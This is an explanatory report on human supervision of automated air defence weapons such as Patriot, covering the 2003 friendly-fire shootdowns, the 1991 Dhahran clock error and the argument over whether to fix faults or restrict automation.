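# Why human-supervised weapons still fail, and whether to fix the faults or limit the automation

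## How air defence weapons are automated and what their operators do

Air defence systems are weapons that find, follow and shoot down aircraft, missiles and other airborne threats. Armed forces in at least 89 countries operate them, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021). Attacking aircraft and missiles became too fast and too numerous for people to handle unaided, so computers do most of the detecting and sorting while a human crew monitors the results.

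That supervision has sometimes failed. On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile system supervised by human operators shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence explained in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) that the system showed the jet as an incoming missile of a type that homes in on radars. The jet did not answer the operators' electronic query, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Whether a supervisor can prevent such a mistake depends on what information they have and how much a computer has already decided before they act.

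### Patriot and its crew

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Eighteen countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a US Army field manual for the early version, described it as the first fully automated, software-driven weapon in American air defence artillery.

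The basic unit is a battery, which consists of a radar, a control station in a truck-mounted shelter, generators, and up to eight launchers. Only the control station is staffed during a battle. Two operators, an officer and an enlisted soldier, sit at display consoles, and a third crew member runs the communications. The manual assigns one console operator to start and monitor engagements and the other to make sure that the battery does not fire on friendly aircraft. A battalion station directs up to six batteries over data links, compares their radar data and passes down orders.

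Much of the human work happens before any aircraft appears. While setting up, the crew and the battalion staff enter the radar's position, the places to defend, the corridors that friendly aircraft will use and the criteria for telling friend from enemy. The software applies these entries until someone changes them, so an error or a poor assumption affects every later decision that relies on it. The operators on shift may not be the people who made the mistake.

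### One engagement, step by step

An engagement begins with detection, as software steers the radar beam across an assigned sector of sky. Operators can narrow the search, but the manual advises against it because a narrower search may find a target late or miss it. If the radar keeps detecting an object, the computer opens a track, a record of the object's position, speed and course. The battalion's computer merges tracks that seem to be the same object seen by different batteries, and if its file overflows, it drops the least threatening tracks. From this point on, operators work with symbols on a screen.

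The system then classifies the track by type of object, such as an aircraft or a missile. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification query. The classification matters a great deal because a crew may have one set of rules for aircraft and another for a missile diving at the crew's radar.

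Determining which side an object belongs to is a separate task. The most direct evidence comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio query that equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer. IFF has several modes, some of which are encrypted. A valid reply in Mode 4, an encrypted mode, automatically makes the track a "true friend", whatever label it had before. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence than a reply, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment also fails to answer.

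The early Patriot computer scored tracks that lacked that proof. It added points for friendly behaviour, such as flying in a safe-passage corridor, and subtracted points for hostile signs, such as entering prohibited airspace or jamming the radar. Every few seconds it recalculated the total and labelled the track friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. The Army fixed three sets of point values, for peacetime, rising tension and war, and the crew chose which set to use. An operator could overrule most labels.

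Rules of engagement are orders that state when a crew may fire. Commanders enter part of them into the computer as a "weapons control status", which covers either the battery's whole area or a marked block of airspace. Under "weapons hold", the system does not fire by itself, but an operator may still engage a hostile track. Under "weapons tight", it may fire automatically on tracks labelled hostile, and under "weapons free", on unknown tracks as well. The system never fires on a track labelled friend. In automatic mode, an aircraft's label can therefore determine whether the system attacks it.

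The computer then works out which of the eligible tracks threaten something the battery defends, and places the most dangerous in a queue. Patriot's two engagement modes differ only from this point on. In semi-automatic mode, the system proposes engagements and an operator must authorise each one at the console. In automatic mode, the system works through the queue and fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the division of work in much the same way. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first studied Patriot in the late 1970s.

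| Step | The system | The operator in semi-automatic mode | The operator in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | Steers the radar, opens and updates tracks | Watches; can drop a track | The same |
| Classification and IFF | Labels the track, sends the query, reads any reply | Compares the label with outside information; can change it | The same |
| Rules of engagement | Applies the weapons control status and ranks the threats | Judges whether the rules permit this shot | Must notice if they do not |
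| Decision to fire | Proposes a target, or fires on it, according to mode | Authorises, or no missile leaves | Intervenes, or the missile leaves |
| Launch and flight | Launches the missile and guides it | Can abort | Can abort |

After the decision, the control station's computer sends a launch command to one of the launchers. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a later Army manual, the radar then picks up the missile in flight and a two-way data link opens between the missile and the ground. With the older missiles, the radar illuminates the target, the missile senses the reflection and reports its aiming error, and the computer sends back corrections until a proximity fuse sets off the warhead. The newer PAC-3 missile has its own accurate seeker and destroys the target by colliding with it. The operators do not steer either type of missile, but they can abort it in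 flight. According to the 1987 manual, they can also destroy all missiles in the air by switching off the radar's transmissions, but the battery then loses every track it holds.

In semi-automatic mode, a person must approve each attack, so writers on automated weapons say the operator is *in the loop*. In automatic mode, the operator is *on the loop*, watching the system with the power to veto an attack. Being on the loop is a form of supervisory control, which means monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it errs.

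These labels are a little misleading because they describe only the firing decision. Patriot has a separate switch for identification, which the U.S. Army preferred to leave on automatic. It reasoned that the computer labelled tracks faster and more consistently than people did, and that operators would be free to study the unusual cases. This is sensible enough, but it means a crew can be fully in the loop for firing while the computer has supplied nearly all the grounds for the decision. Bode and Watts add that when time is short, even a requirement for approval can become in practice a brief chance to object.

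### Where the automatic mode came from

Patriot's semi-automatic mode was a modest step beyond its predecessor, Hawk, but its automatic mode was a much larger jump. An engineer at the prime contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's control logic came from Safeguard, the first American anti-ballistic-missile system to enter operation. The United States deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s, then gave it up under an arms treaty with the Soviet Union.

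Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once it had permission to begin, the computer controlled the battle. Hawley considers this reasonable for that purpose, because the tolerance for risk in a nuclear exchange is very high and a wasted interceptor matters little compared with a warhead that gets through.

Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly jets may be flying home among the threats. Tracks are more ambiguous there, and mislabelling one is both more likely and more dangerous. Hawley calls this difficulty brittleness, meaning an automated system's inability to handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. He also complains that the automated mode is nearly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement under way.

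The many settings in the 1987 manual don't necessarily contradict him, because most apply to whole areas or whole classes of track, and crews set many of them in advance. They include three weight sets, blocks of restricted airspace, and the hold, tight and free statuses. For a single doubtful track, the operator can change the label to friend, which takes it out of automatic engagement, or override the engagement itself. *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, another Army manual, confirms that the override covers any automatic decision to engage. But the operator must realise that the computer is wrong before using either control.

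The Safeguard story rests on one engineer's remark, which Hawley reported decades later, so it would be unwise to treat it as documented history. Hawley's argument does not depend on the story being exact, because a mode that fires unless someone objects suits an uncluttered sky better than a crowded one, regardless of who wrote the code.

The Army was wary of Patriot's automatic mode at first. Early studies in which Hawley took part found it unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and he recalls that when Patriot entered service in 1984 the guidance was to leave it off. But engaging a ballistic missile is too quick and intricate for a person to direct, so crews switched to automatic in the 1991 Gulf War to fire at Iraq's Scud missiles. By Hawley's account, the Army came out of the war overconfident and was still relying on the mode in 2003.

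### Aegis, Phalanx and the wider record

Navies have their own automated air defence weapons. Aegis is the US Navy's ship-borne combat system for air defence, and one variant can intercept ballistic missiles. In 1988, an Aegis ship shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Phalanx is a much smaller system, a radar-directed gun that serves as a warship's last defence against an incoming missile. The US Navy developed it after Soviet-made missiles sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967, and by 2017 its makers had produced more than 850 for over twenty countries.

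Descriptions of human control can be ambiguous, as two accounts of the Phalanx gun show. In 2014 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that a human must authorise the release of weapons even with Phalanx. Watts reported in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a parliamentary inquiry, that the gun can detect, track and engage missiles without immediate human supervision once its crew activates automatic mode. Both statements can be true if switching on that mode counts as authorising whatever follows, but a listener could easily take the minister to mean that a human approves each engagement.

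This report defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, which is close to the US military's own definition. Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode fit this definition, because they don't need an operator's approval to attack, though an operator may be able to stop them. International talks on autonomous weapons have nevertheless focused mainly on future weapons, and Bode and Watts object that this overlooks decades of practice with existing ones.

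Supervised air defence provides the most experience anyone has with weapons that can choose targets and fire while a person watches. States have used it in war for decades, and some of its accidents have led to official inquiries that describe what the operators saw and did. But the record is incomplete. Bode and Watts built their catalogue of 28 systems from open sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and Watts concedes that outsiders usually cannot verify what part an operator played in a given strike. Air defence also differs from some of the other weapons under discussion because it protects a known place and many of its targets are missiles, which have nobody aboard.

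### What people propose to do about it

On the fault-fixing view, such accidents come from particular faults in software, displays and design, and the remedy is to fix those faults and keep the automation. The British response to the Tornado's loss largely took this approach. It included a recommendation to modify the aircraft so that a cockpit warning would come on for any IFF failure.

Supporters of the restriction view believe that people cannot supervise such weapons reliably, so what the weapons may do automatically must be limited. Bode and Watts want a treaty that requires meaningful human control, the standard that people must understand, judge and be able to stop a weapon's use of force. Few who argue this way would abandon automation altogether. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks such a treaty, accepted in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to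 remain under meaningful human control. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode but thinks heavy automation is necessary against a mass missile attack.

Others accept that operators are poor supervisors but argue that, if people cannot be counted on to catch a machine's error in time, it is better to rely on machines that have passed demanding tests than on a last-moment human veto. Much of the disagreement among the three camps is about whether training and organisation can prevent these accidents, and whether testing can find the faults before a weapon is used in war.

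## What happened in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

All three camps cite the same events from the invasion of Iraq. Between 22 March and 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. In the same period, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his aircraft. Britain published detailed findings on the Tornado, but the US Army kept its own board's reports secret. Much of what outsiders know about the F/A-18 shootdown comes from Hawley, who read documents from the inquiries.

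### Few missiles and many friendly aircraft

Patriot was in Iraq and Kuwait to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. But crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which threaten a battery by homing in on its radar's emissions.

The United States deployed up to 40 Patriot batteries, and four allied countries brought another 22. Their crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and one as a probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile the crews engaged.

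No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked the newspaper why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since anything flying was almost certainly American or British. In both shootdowns, the crews thought they were firing at an incoming missile because that was what their screens showed.

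Pilots already knew that Patriot was a danger to them. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew F/A-18s for the US Navy, named Patriot as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home. He also described the aerial corridors that kept more than a thousand aircraft a day from colliding over Iraq.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams had just begun their descent and were a little below 18,000 feet when the missile hit. It was 23:48 on 22 March in Britain and 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so accounts of the accident give both dates.

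A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their system displayed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. When an IFF query went unanswered, they fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence did not state which engagement mode the battery was in, but it described the crew as launching the missile. The Tornado shootdown is therefore much stronger evidence about people accepting a machine's classification than about machines firing by themselves.

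Patriot classified an RAF Tornado descending towards its base as an anti-radiation missile. The system's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and the Tornado fitted them. The RAF board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The missing IFF reply had contributed to the classification on the screen, and the crew found the same missing reply when they checked. Anyone who took it as confirmation of the classification would have counted the same evidence twice. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

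The investigators found no firm evidence that the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment answered any query during the mission. The equipment had worked when ground crew tested it before the engines started, and a British air defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. The investigators ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off. The most likely explanation was a power failure, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit.

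The missing warning mattered because the airmen could use the procedure for returning without IFF only if they knew theirs had failed. The board also found the written instructions on flying without IFF misleading. Main and Williams followed the published speeds and heights for their return, but the people who wrote those procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach. If they had, the Tornado might have taken another route.

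All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board judged that this made the accident more likely. The codes might not have helped with this flight, however, because a power failure could have disabled both modes.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had proper voice and data links. The Ministry of Defence called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked largely alone, not that its computer chose targets. The poor connection may explain the missing codes. It also left the crew without a wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

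The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their exercises had focused on generic threats and included little on Iraq's weapons or false alarms. Waiting also looked dangerous because, if the symbol on their screen was right, a missile was heading for their radar.

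Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, gave a much shorter decision time for the Tornado case, less than ten seconds. He mentioned the figure in passing, while discussing how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, and did not explain how he arrived at it. The RAF board's estimate is better supported because the board had the jet's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, though the two figures may measure different parts of the engagement. A minute is long enough to question a classification if the crew has other information to compare it with, but this crew had very little.

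American and British officials emphasized different causes. US Central Command, which ran the war, said that Patriot misidentified the jet because its transponder had failed, and that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" within existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, of which five concerned the Patriot battery and its rules and only one was the jet's faulty IFF. The British version is more useful for preventing another accident, because some transponders will always fail in a large air campaign and the American summary does not explain why one failure was enough to bring an aircraft down.

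### The F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile in response, which disabled the battery without injuring anyone. The date and place come from the Los Angeles Times. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) dates the incident a day later.

The Patriot did not fire. The pilot believed he was attacking an enemy missile battery, according to the one sentence on the incident in the Defense Science Board's public summary. Coyle thought the pilot probably knew a ground radar was tracking him but may have mistaken it for an Iraqi one. Coyle also thought the pilot had done the right thing.

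A lock alone doesn't show that a launch was coming, although the newspaper described this one as preparation for a launch and the F-16 as a narrow escape. Another pilot, whom Ding quotes from Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, complained afterwards that Patriot crews "were locking us up on a regular basis" and that pilots had no idea where the batteries were. If that experience was typical, the lock was routine and the F-16 pilot's response was unusual. Identification was also a problem on both sides, since the battery's crew and the pilot each lacked reliable information about the other.

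### The F/A-18

On 2 April, a Patriot missile hit Nathan White's F/A-18C near Karbala, south of Baghdad, and killed him. Early reports conflicted on whether Iraqi or friendly fire had downed the jet, and Central Command later said it believed a Patriot was responsible, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*. White had seen the missile coming and tried to dodge it, according to The National Interest's *Fact*, which draws on Lambeth's history.

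Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the downed Navy jet because its commander, General John Abizaid, asked for a review of them. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries who mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and found that soldiers had also broken standard launch procedures. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the published summary did not specify which procedures were broken or explain the mistake.

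Hawley's 2017 account of the launch is the fullest public one. After the Tornado shootdown, he writes, commanders wanted a second check before any missile was fired, so units put their launchers on standby but left the computer in automatic mode. The system could still detect a threat and select it for engagement, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who supervised the batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," so that they would be prepared if he decided to engage. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as the first launcher became available. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

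The interceptor was a PAC-3. There was no ballistic missile for its seeker to find, and the PAC-3 hit White's jet instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

Central Command said that the crews misidentified White's aircraft, and the Defense Science Board likewise described a coalition aircraft that Patriot had classified as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, however, the missile track was false from the start and the jet was simply in the wrong place. Better classification rules might help when the system mislabels a real object, but they would do less about a track with no object behind it, which calls for better radar processing or a comparison with another sensor.

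Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Ding is more specific, saying that several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft and their pulses combined to produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. If that is right, it was less of a coincidence that a friendly jet was near the false track. One of Ding's two sources is a 2004 paper by Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a long-standing critic of Patriot, who called the explanation "an informed guess" in the paper's title. Interference is a plausible cause, but the exact mechanism remains uncertain.

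The standby arrangement was a precaution in response to the Tornado accident, but it played a part in the next accident ten days later. It probably did not make a launch more likely than automatic mode alone would have, because with the launchers already at ready, the system would presumably have fired at the false track sooner. Standby gave the tactical director a chance to prevent the launch, but he gave up that chance without realising it.

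The precaution blocked the launchers but left the system in automatic mode, so readying a launcher also authorised an engagement. The order to ready the launchers sounded like preparation, and in semi-automatic mode it would have been only that. But commanders had a reason not to switch modes, since they needed automatic mode against the ballistic missiles that Patriot had been deployed to stop. The Army later gave operators a dedicated control that required their consent to each engagement.

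The dates leave some doubt about whether units adopted the standby practice before White's death. In an earlier article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley wrote that some units adopted it after the "fratricides", in the plural. The National Interest also places a ban on fully automatic launcher modes after White's death. These accounts are consistent if a few units began the practice after the Tornado shootdown and others followed after the F/A-18 shootdown. The order to ready the launchers also makes little sense unless they were already on standby. Even so, the claim that the precaution came first and contributed to White's death depends on one expert's account, published 14 years later.

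An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch, when the board thought he had enough evidence to abort. Hawley objected that this was hindsight. He thought the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do, which is hard to reconcile with Central Command's finding that soldiers broke procedure. An outsider cannot resolve this conflict without knowing which procedures the investigators meant. White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, told the press that he did not hold the soldiers responsible and wanted no punishment.

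### Causes behind the individual mistakes

Several inquiries looked for causes beyond the crews. The Defense Science Board warned that the incidents generally involved complex chains of failures and that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It still identified some broad weaknesses, including Mode 4 IFF, which had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting repair. Coyle complained of similar neglect in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), saying that joint tests as far back as the early 1990s had revealed communications problems when air defence systems were used to distinguish friend from foe.

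Information also moved between systems less well than planners tended to assume. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft lacked the links and software to match one another's tracks reliably. The Board concluded that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and that in some cases even its connection to battalion headquarters was weak. The battery that shot down the Tornado had a severe form of this common problem because it was missing communications equipment.

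The Board also thought that Patriot's operating methods, displays and software were poorly suited to the war in Iraq. Crews used a largely automatic system and trusted its software, which would make sense during a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq they faced an occasional missile among thousands of friendly flights. The Board recommended more operator involvement and control.

The U.S. Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* said as early as September 2003 that problems with training and with connecting different systems may have contributed to the friendly-fire incidents. In the extracts that Hawley quotes, the Army's board of inquiry was harsher, criticising training built on "rote drills" and judging Patriot too lethal for crews with so little preparation.

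In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the human side of the accidents. Hawley's team concluded that designers had automated one function after another without working out what was left for the operators or whether people could do it. The Army then put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and encouraged them to trust the system without question. This led to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The team also learned that Patriot had misclassified tracks in operational tests before the war. Developers had not fully corrected the problem, and the operators' training did not warn them about it.

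Hawley was not neutral about this evidence, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. But the Defense Science Board, which finished its work before his team reported, also found that the operators had too little control.

### Two in eleven or three in twelve

Writers often summarise Patriot's record in the war with one of two figures. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, nine against ballistic missiles and two involving friendly fire, which gives a friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent. Ding, citing Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, gives three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent. The figures differ because Ding's includes the F-16 incident, which adds one to both counts.

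The Defense Science Board also refers to three fratricide incidents, but it specifies that Patriot fired in only two of them. In the third, an F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot unit. Two in eleven engagements is therefore the better figure for how often Patriot crews fired at the wrong target, while three is a reasonable count of the times a Patriot unit fired on a friendly aircraft or the reverse. Postol and other critics questioned the claim that Patriot had destroyed all nine missiles, but a miss is still an engagement, so the total remains eleven.

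Neither percentage measures how often Patriot misidentified the aircraft it detected. The Board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could produce a few deaths. Because there were so few enemy missiles to shoot at, a couple of those errors made up a large share of the firings. After White's death, the Air Force began requiring Patriot crews to get its specific permission before firing, and they launched nothing more in that war.

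### The causes by type

The table sorts the main causes by what would have had to change. Some could fit two categories. For instance, the missing Mode 1 codes may have resulted from the missing communications equipment. The table omits Central Command's finding about broken launch procedures, which cannot be sorted without details.

| Contributing cause | Incident | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
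| Criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad | Tornado | Software | Ministry of Defence |
| The jet's IFF did not reply | Tornado | Equipment | Ministry of Defence |
| Some IFF power failures gave no cockpit warning | Tornado | Display | Ministry of Defence |
| The battery's communications equipment had not arrived | Tornado | Equipment | Ministry of Defence |
| Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes | Tornado | Command | Ministry of Defence |
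| Crews practised fast reactions, with little work on false alarms | Tornado | Training | Ministry of Defence |
| Self-defence rules did not protect a misclassified friendly aircraft | Tornado | Rules | Ministry of Defence |
| Instructions on flying without IFF were misleading | Tornado | Rules | Ministry of Defence |
| Planners ignored Patriot positions when setting return routes | Tornado | Command | Ministry of Defence |
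| Pilots did not know where the Patriot batteries were | F-16 | Command | Ding |
| Radar interference produced a false missile track | F/A-18 | Equipment | Hawley |
| Automatic mode fired once a launcher was ready | F/A-18 | Software | Hawley |
| Commanders put launchers on standby but kept automatic mode on | F/A-18 | Command | Hawley |
| The tactical director did not know or remember what "ready" would do | F/A-18 | Training | Hawley |
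| Air defence systems could not reliably share and match tracks | General | Equipment | Defense Science Board |
| Patriot's displays did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft | General | Display | Defense Science Board |
| Operators did not learn about known misclassification problems | General | Training | Hawley |

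## The case for finding and fixing the faults

Almost every cause of the 2003 accidents suggests a specific repair. Programmers can tighten the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, crews can load the missing codes, and engineers can add a cockpit warning for a dead transponder. Supporters of fixing the faults expect each repair to make another accident a little less likely.

Few people defend finding and fixing faults as a general doctrine. It is mostly the working assumption of the boards of inquiry and weapons programme offices that recommend and carry out repairs. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks essay on weapons development, comes closest to stating it. The essay argues that setbacks are a necessary part of design, and that militaries should study failures in order to remove the problems, without letting every round of bad headlines halt the work. It adds that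 if a problem cannot be removed, the responsible agency has to decide whether to manage the remaining risk or scrap the weapon.

Welsh (2015) took a similar attitude to a different problem in *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*. He refused to sign an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Critics doubted that machines could tell soldiers from civilians or weigh civilian deaths against a military gain, and Welsh thought AI researchers were best placed to solve such problems. If they proved that machines could not do these things, he thought they should "design a better machine".

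Some other defenders of autonomous weapons, such as Heller (2023) in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argue mainly from the failings of human soldiers. That argument is separate from the case for fixing the faults, because someone could think highly of Patriot's operators and still want to repair and keep its computer.

The case for fixing the faults also depends on how useful the automation is. More than 30 nations defend ships, vehicles and bases with human-supervised autonomous weapons, according to the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017). They do so largely because people often cannot respond in time, as *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* points out. Hawley writes that operators can also trust automation too little, and that a crew that insists on directing each engagement might not cope with a mass missile attack.

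Restricting a weapon can weaken a defence, as happened in the 2003 war. The Air Force required Patriot crews to get its permission before firing, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so the rule in effect stopped Patriot from defending against them. The gap in the defence did no harm because no more missiles came. In 1991, however, a Patriot battery had failed to fire at an incoming missile.

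### The rounding error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 98. Alpha Battery, one of six Patriot batteries around the city's airfields and ports, was switched on but never engaged the Scud. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

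Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment it started, and stored the count as a whole number. To use the count in a calculation, it had to convert it into seconds by multiplying by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 goes on forever, as one third does in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 binary digits. It had to cut the number off. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the shortened value was too small by one part in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. Each tick of the clock therefore lost

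0.1 × 2<sup>−20</sup> ≈ 0.000000095 seconds.

Alpha Battery had been running for about 100 hours, which is 360,000 seconds, or 3.6 million ticks. Over that many ticks, the error per tick added up to about 0.34 seconds.

A third of a second matters when the target is a Scud. After the radar first detected an object that might be one, the computer predicted where it would be next and processed only the radar returns from that area, which engineers call the range gate. If the object turned up there, the computer accepted it as a Scud and went on tracking it. If not, it dismissed the detection as false. The prediction multiplied the missile's speed by the elapsed time, so an error in the time moved the range gate away from the missile. GAO calculated how far:

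| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

According to the Army's Patriot Project Office, the system could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by half its size, which happened after about 20 hours. At 100 hours the shift was five times that limit. GAO's figure of 687 metres is probably a little high, because at the speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles an hour, a Scud covers about 575 metres in 0.3433 seconds. The table must therefore assume a faster missile. At either distance, the Scud was well outside the area the computer was checking.

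The rounding error alone does not explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the computer shortens both times in the same proportion, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. Skeel attributes the failure to an incomplete improvement to the software. By his account, the clock code was about 20 years old, and programmers had recently added a more accurate time conversion to help Patriot cope with fast ballistic missiles. The program needed the new conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer then subtracted a time converted the old way from one converted more accurately, so the errors no longer cancelled. Skeel bases this account on "further inquiries" without saying whom he asked, but it explains why the errors did not cancel, which GAO's explanation does not.

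The Project Office repaired the fault quickly. On 11 February, it received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours, and it released corrected software five days later. According to *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper that reconstructs the events, the tapes carrying it reached Riyadh on 24 February but did not have the highest delivery priority. They arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

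Crews could have avoided the problem without the new software by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. But Army officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for long enough to matter, and they did not use the Israeli figures to work out when tracking would fail. They could have done so with a simple proportion, since a gate that moves 20 per cent in eight hours moves 50 per cent in 20.

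Accounts differ on whether anyone warned the crews. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), an Associated Press report based on internal Army documents, says no alert went out because technicians considered the problem minor. GAO later found that the Project Office had sent a message on 21 February warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate. The message did not define "very long" or tell crews to restart, so it was of little use even to those who read it.

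Human supervision did not help either. The Scud was about 20 miles away when the battalion commander saw on a monitor that Alpha Battery was not tracking it, according to The Seattle Times. A Scud covers that distance in about 20 seconds.

Dhahran is the best example in favour of fixing faults. Investigators could state the cause as a calculation, programmers could correct it in days, and GAO could check the correction by repeating the arithmetic. The accident also killed far more people than the two mistaken shootdowns of 2003, which shows that a defence that fails to fire can be deadlier than one that fires at the wrong target. But Patriot might not have saved the barracks even with a working range gate, since critics seriously doubted that it could hit Scuds at all.

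The diagnosis is also uncertain, since Army investigators said they would never know for sure why Alpha Battery did not fire. The battery had no data recorder. American commanders had refused to attach portable recorders because they feared the devices would shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and their recordings revealed the fault.

### Errors in code, specifications and displays

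Engineers can fix a coding error quickly because they know what the program should have done. At Dhahran, nobody disputed that the software should count tenths of a second accurately. Many of the faults behind these accidents are harder to define.

In a specification error, the program does what its designers asked, but they asked for the wrong thing. The criteria that made a Tornado look like an anti-radiation missile were one example. The failure at Dhahran also involved a specification error, because the designers expected Patriot to move often and to operate for only a few hours in each place. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* found that defining requirements was a recurring difficulty in US defence software, and that testers sometimes used inaccurate models or never tested the complete system.

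A bad specification may have no clearly correct replacement. Narrower criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile protect friendly jets, but they also make a battery more likely to overlook a real missile aimed at its radar. Someone has to decide how many mistakes of each kind to accept, and the answer depends on the enemy. The narrower criteria that the RAF board wanted would have suited Iraq in 2003 but might be dangerous in another war.

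Display faults concern what operators can see and control. Hawley remembers an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings", as he told Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, for *Machine Failing*. Hawley had found the problem in tests with users, but the Army had already spent the money and fielded it anyway. Software like this can meet every technical requirement and still cause users to make mistakes.

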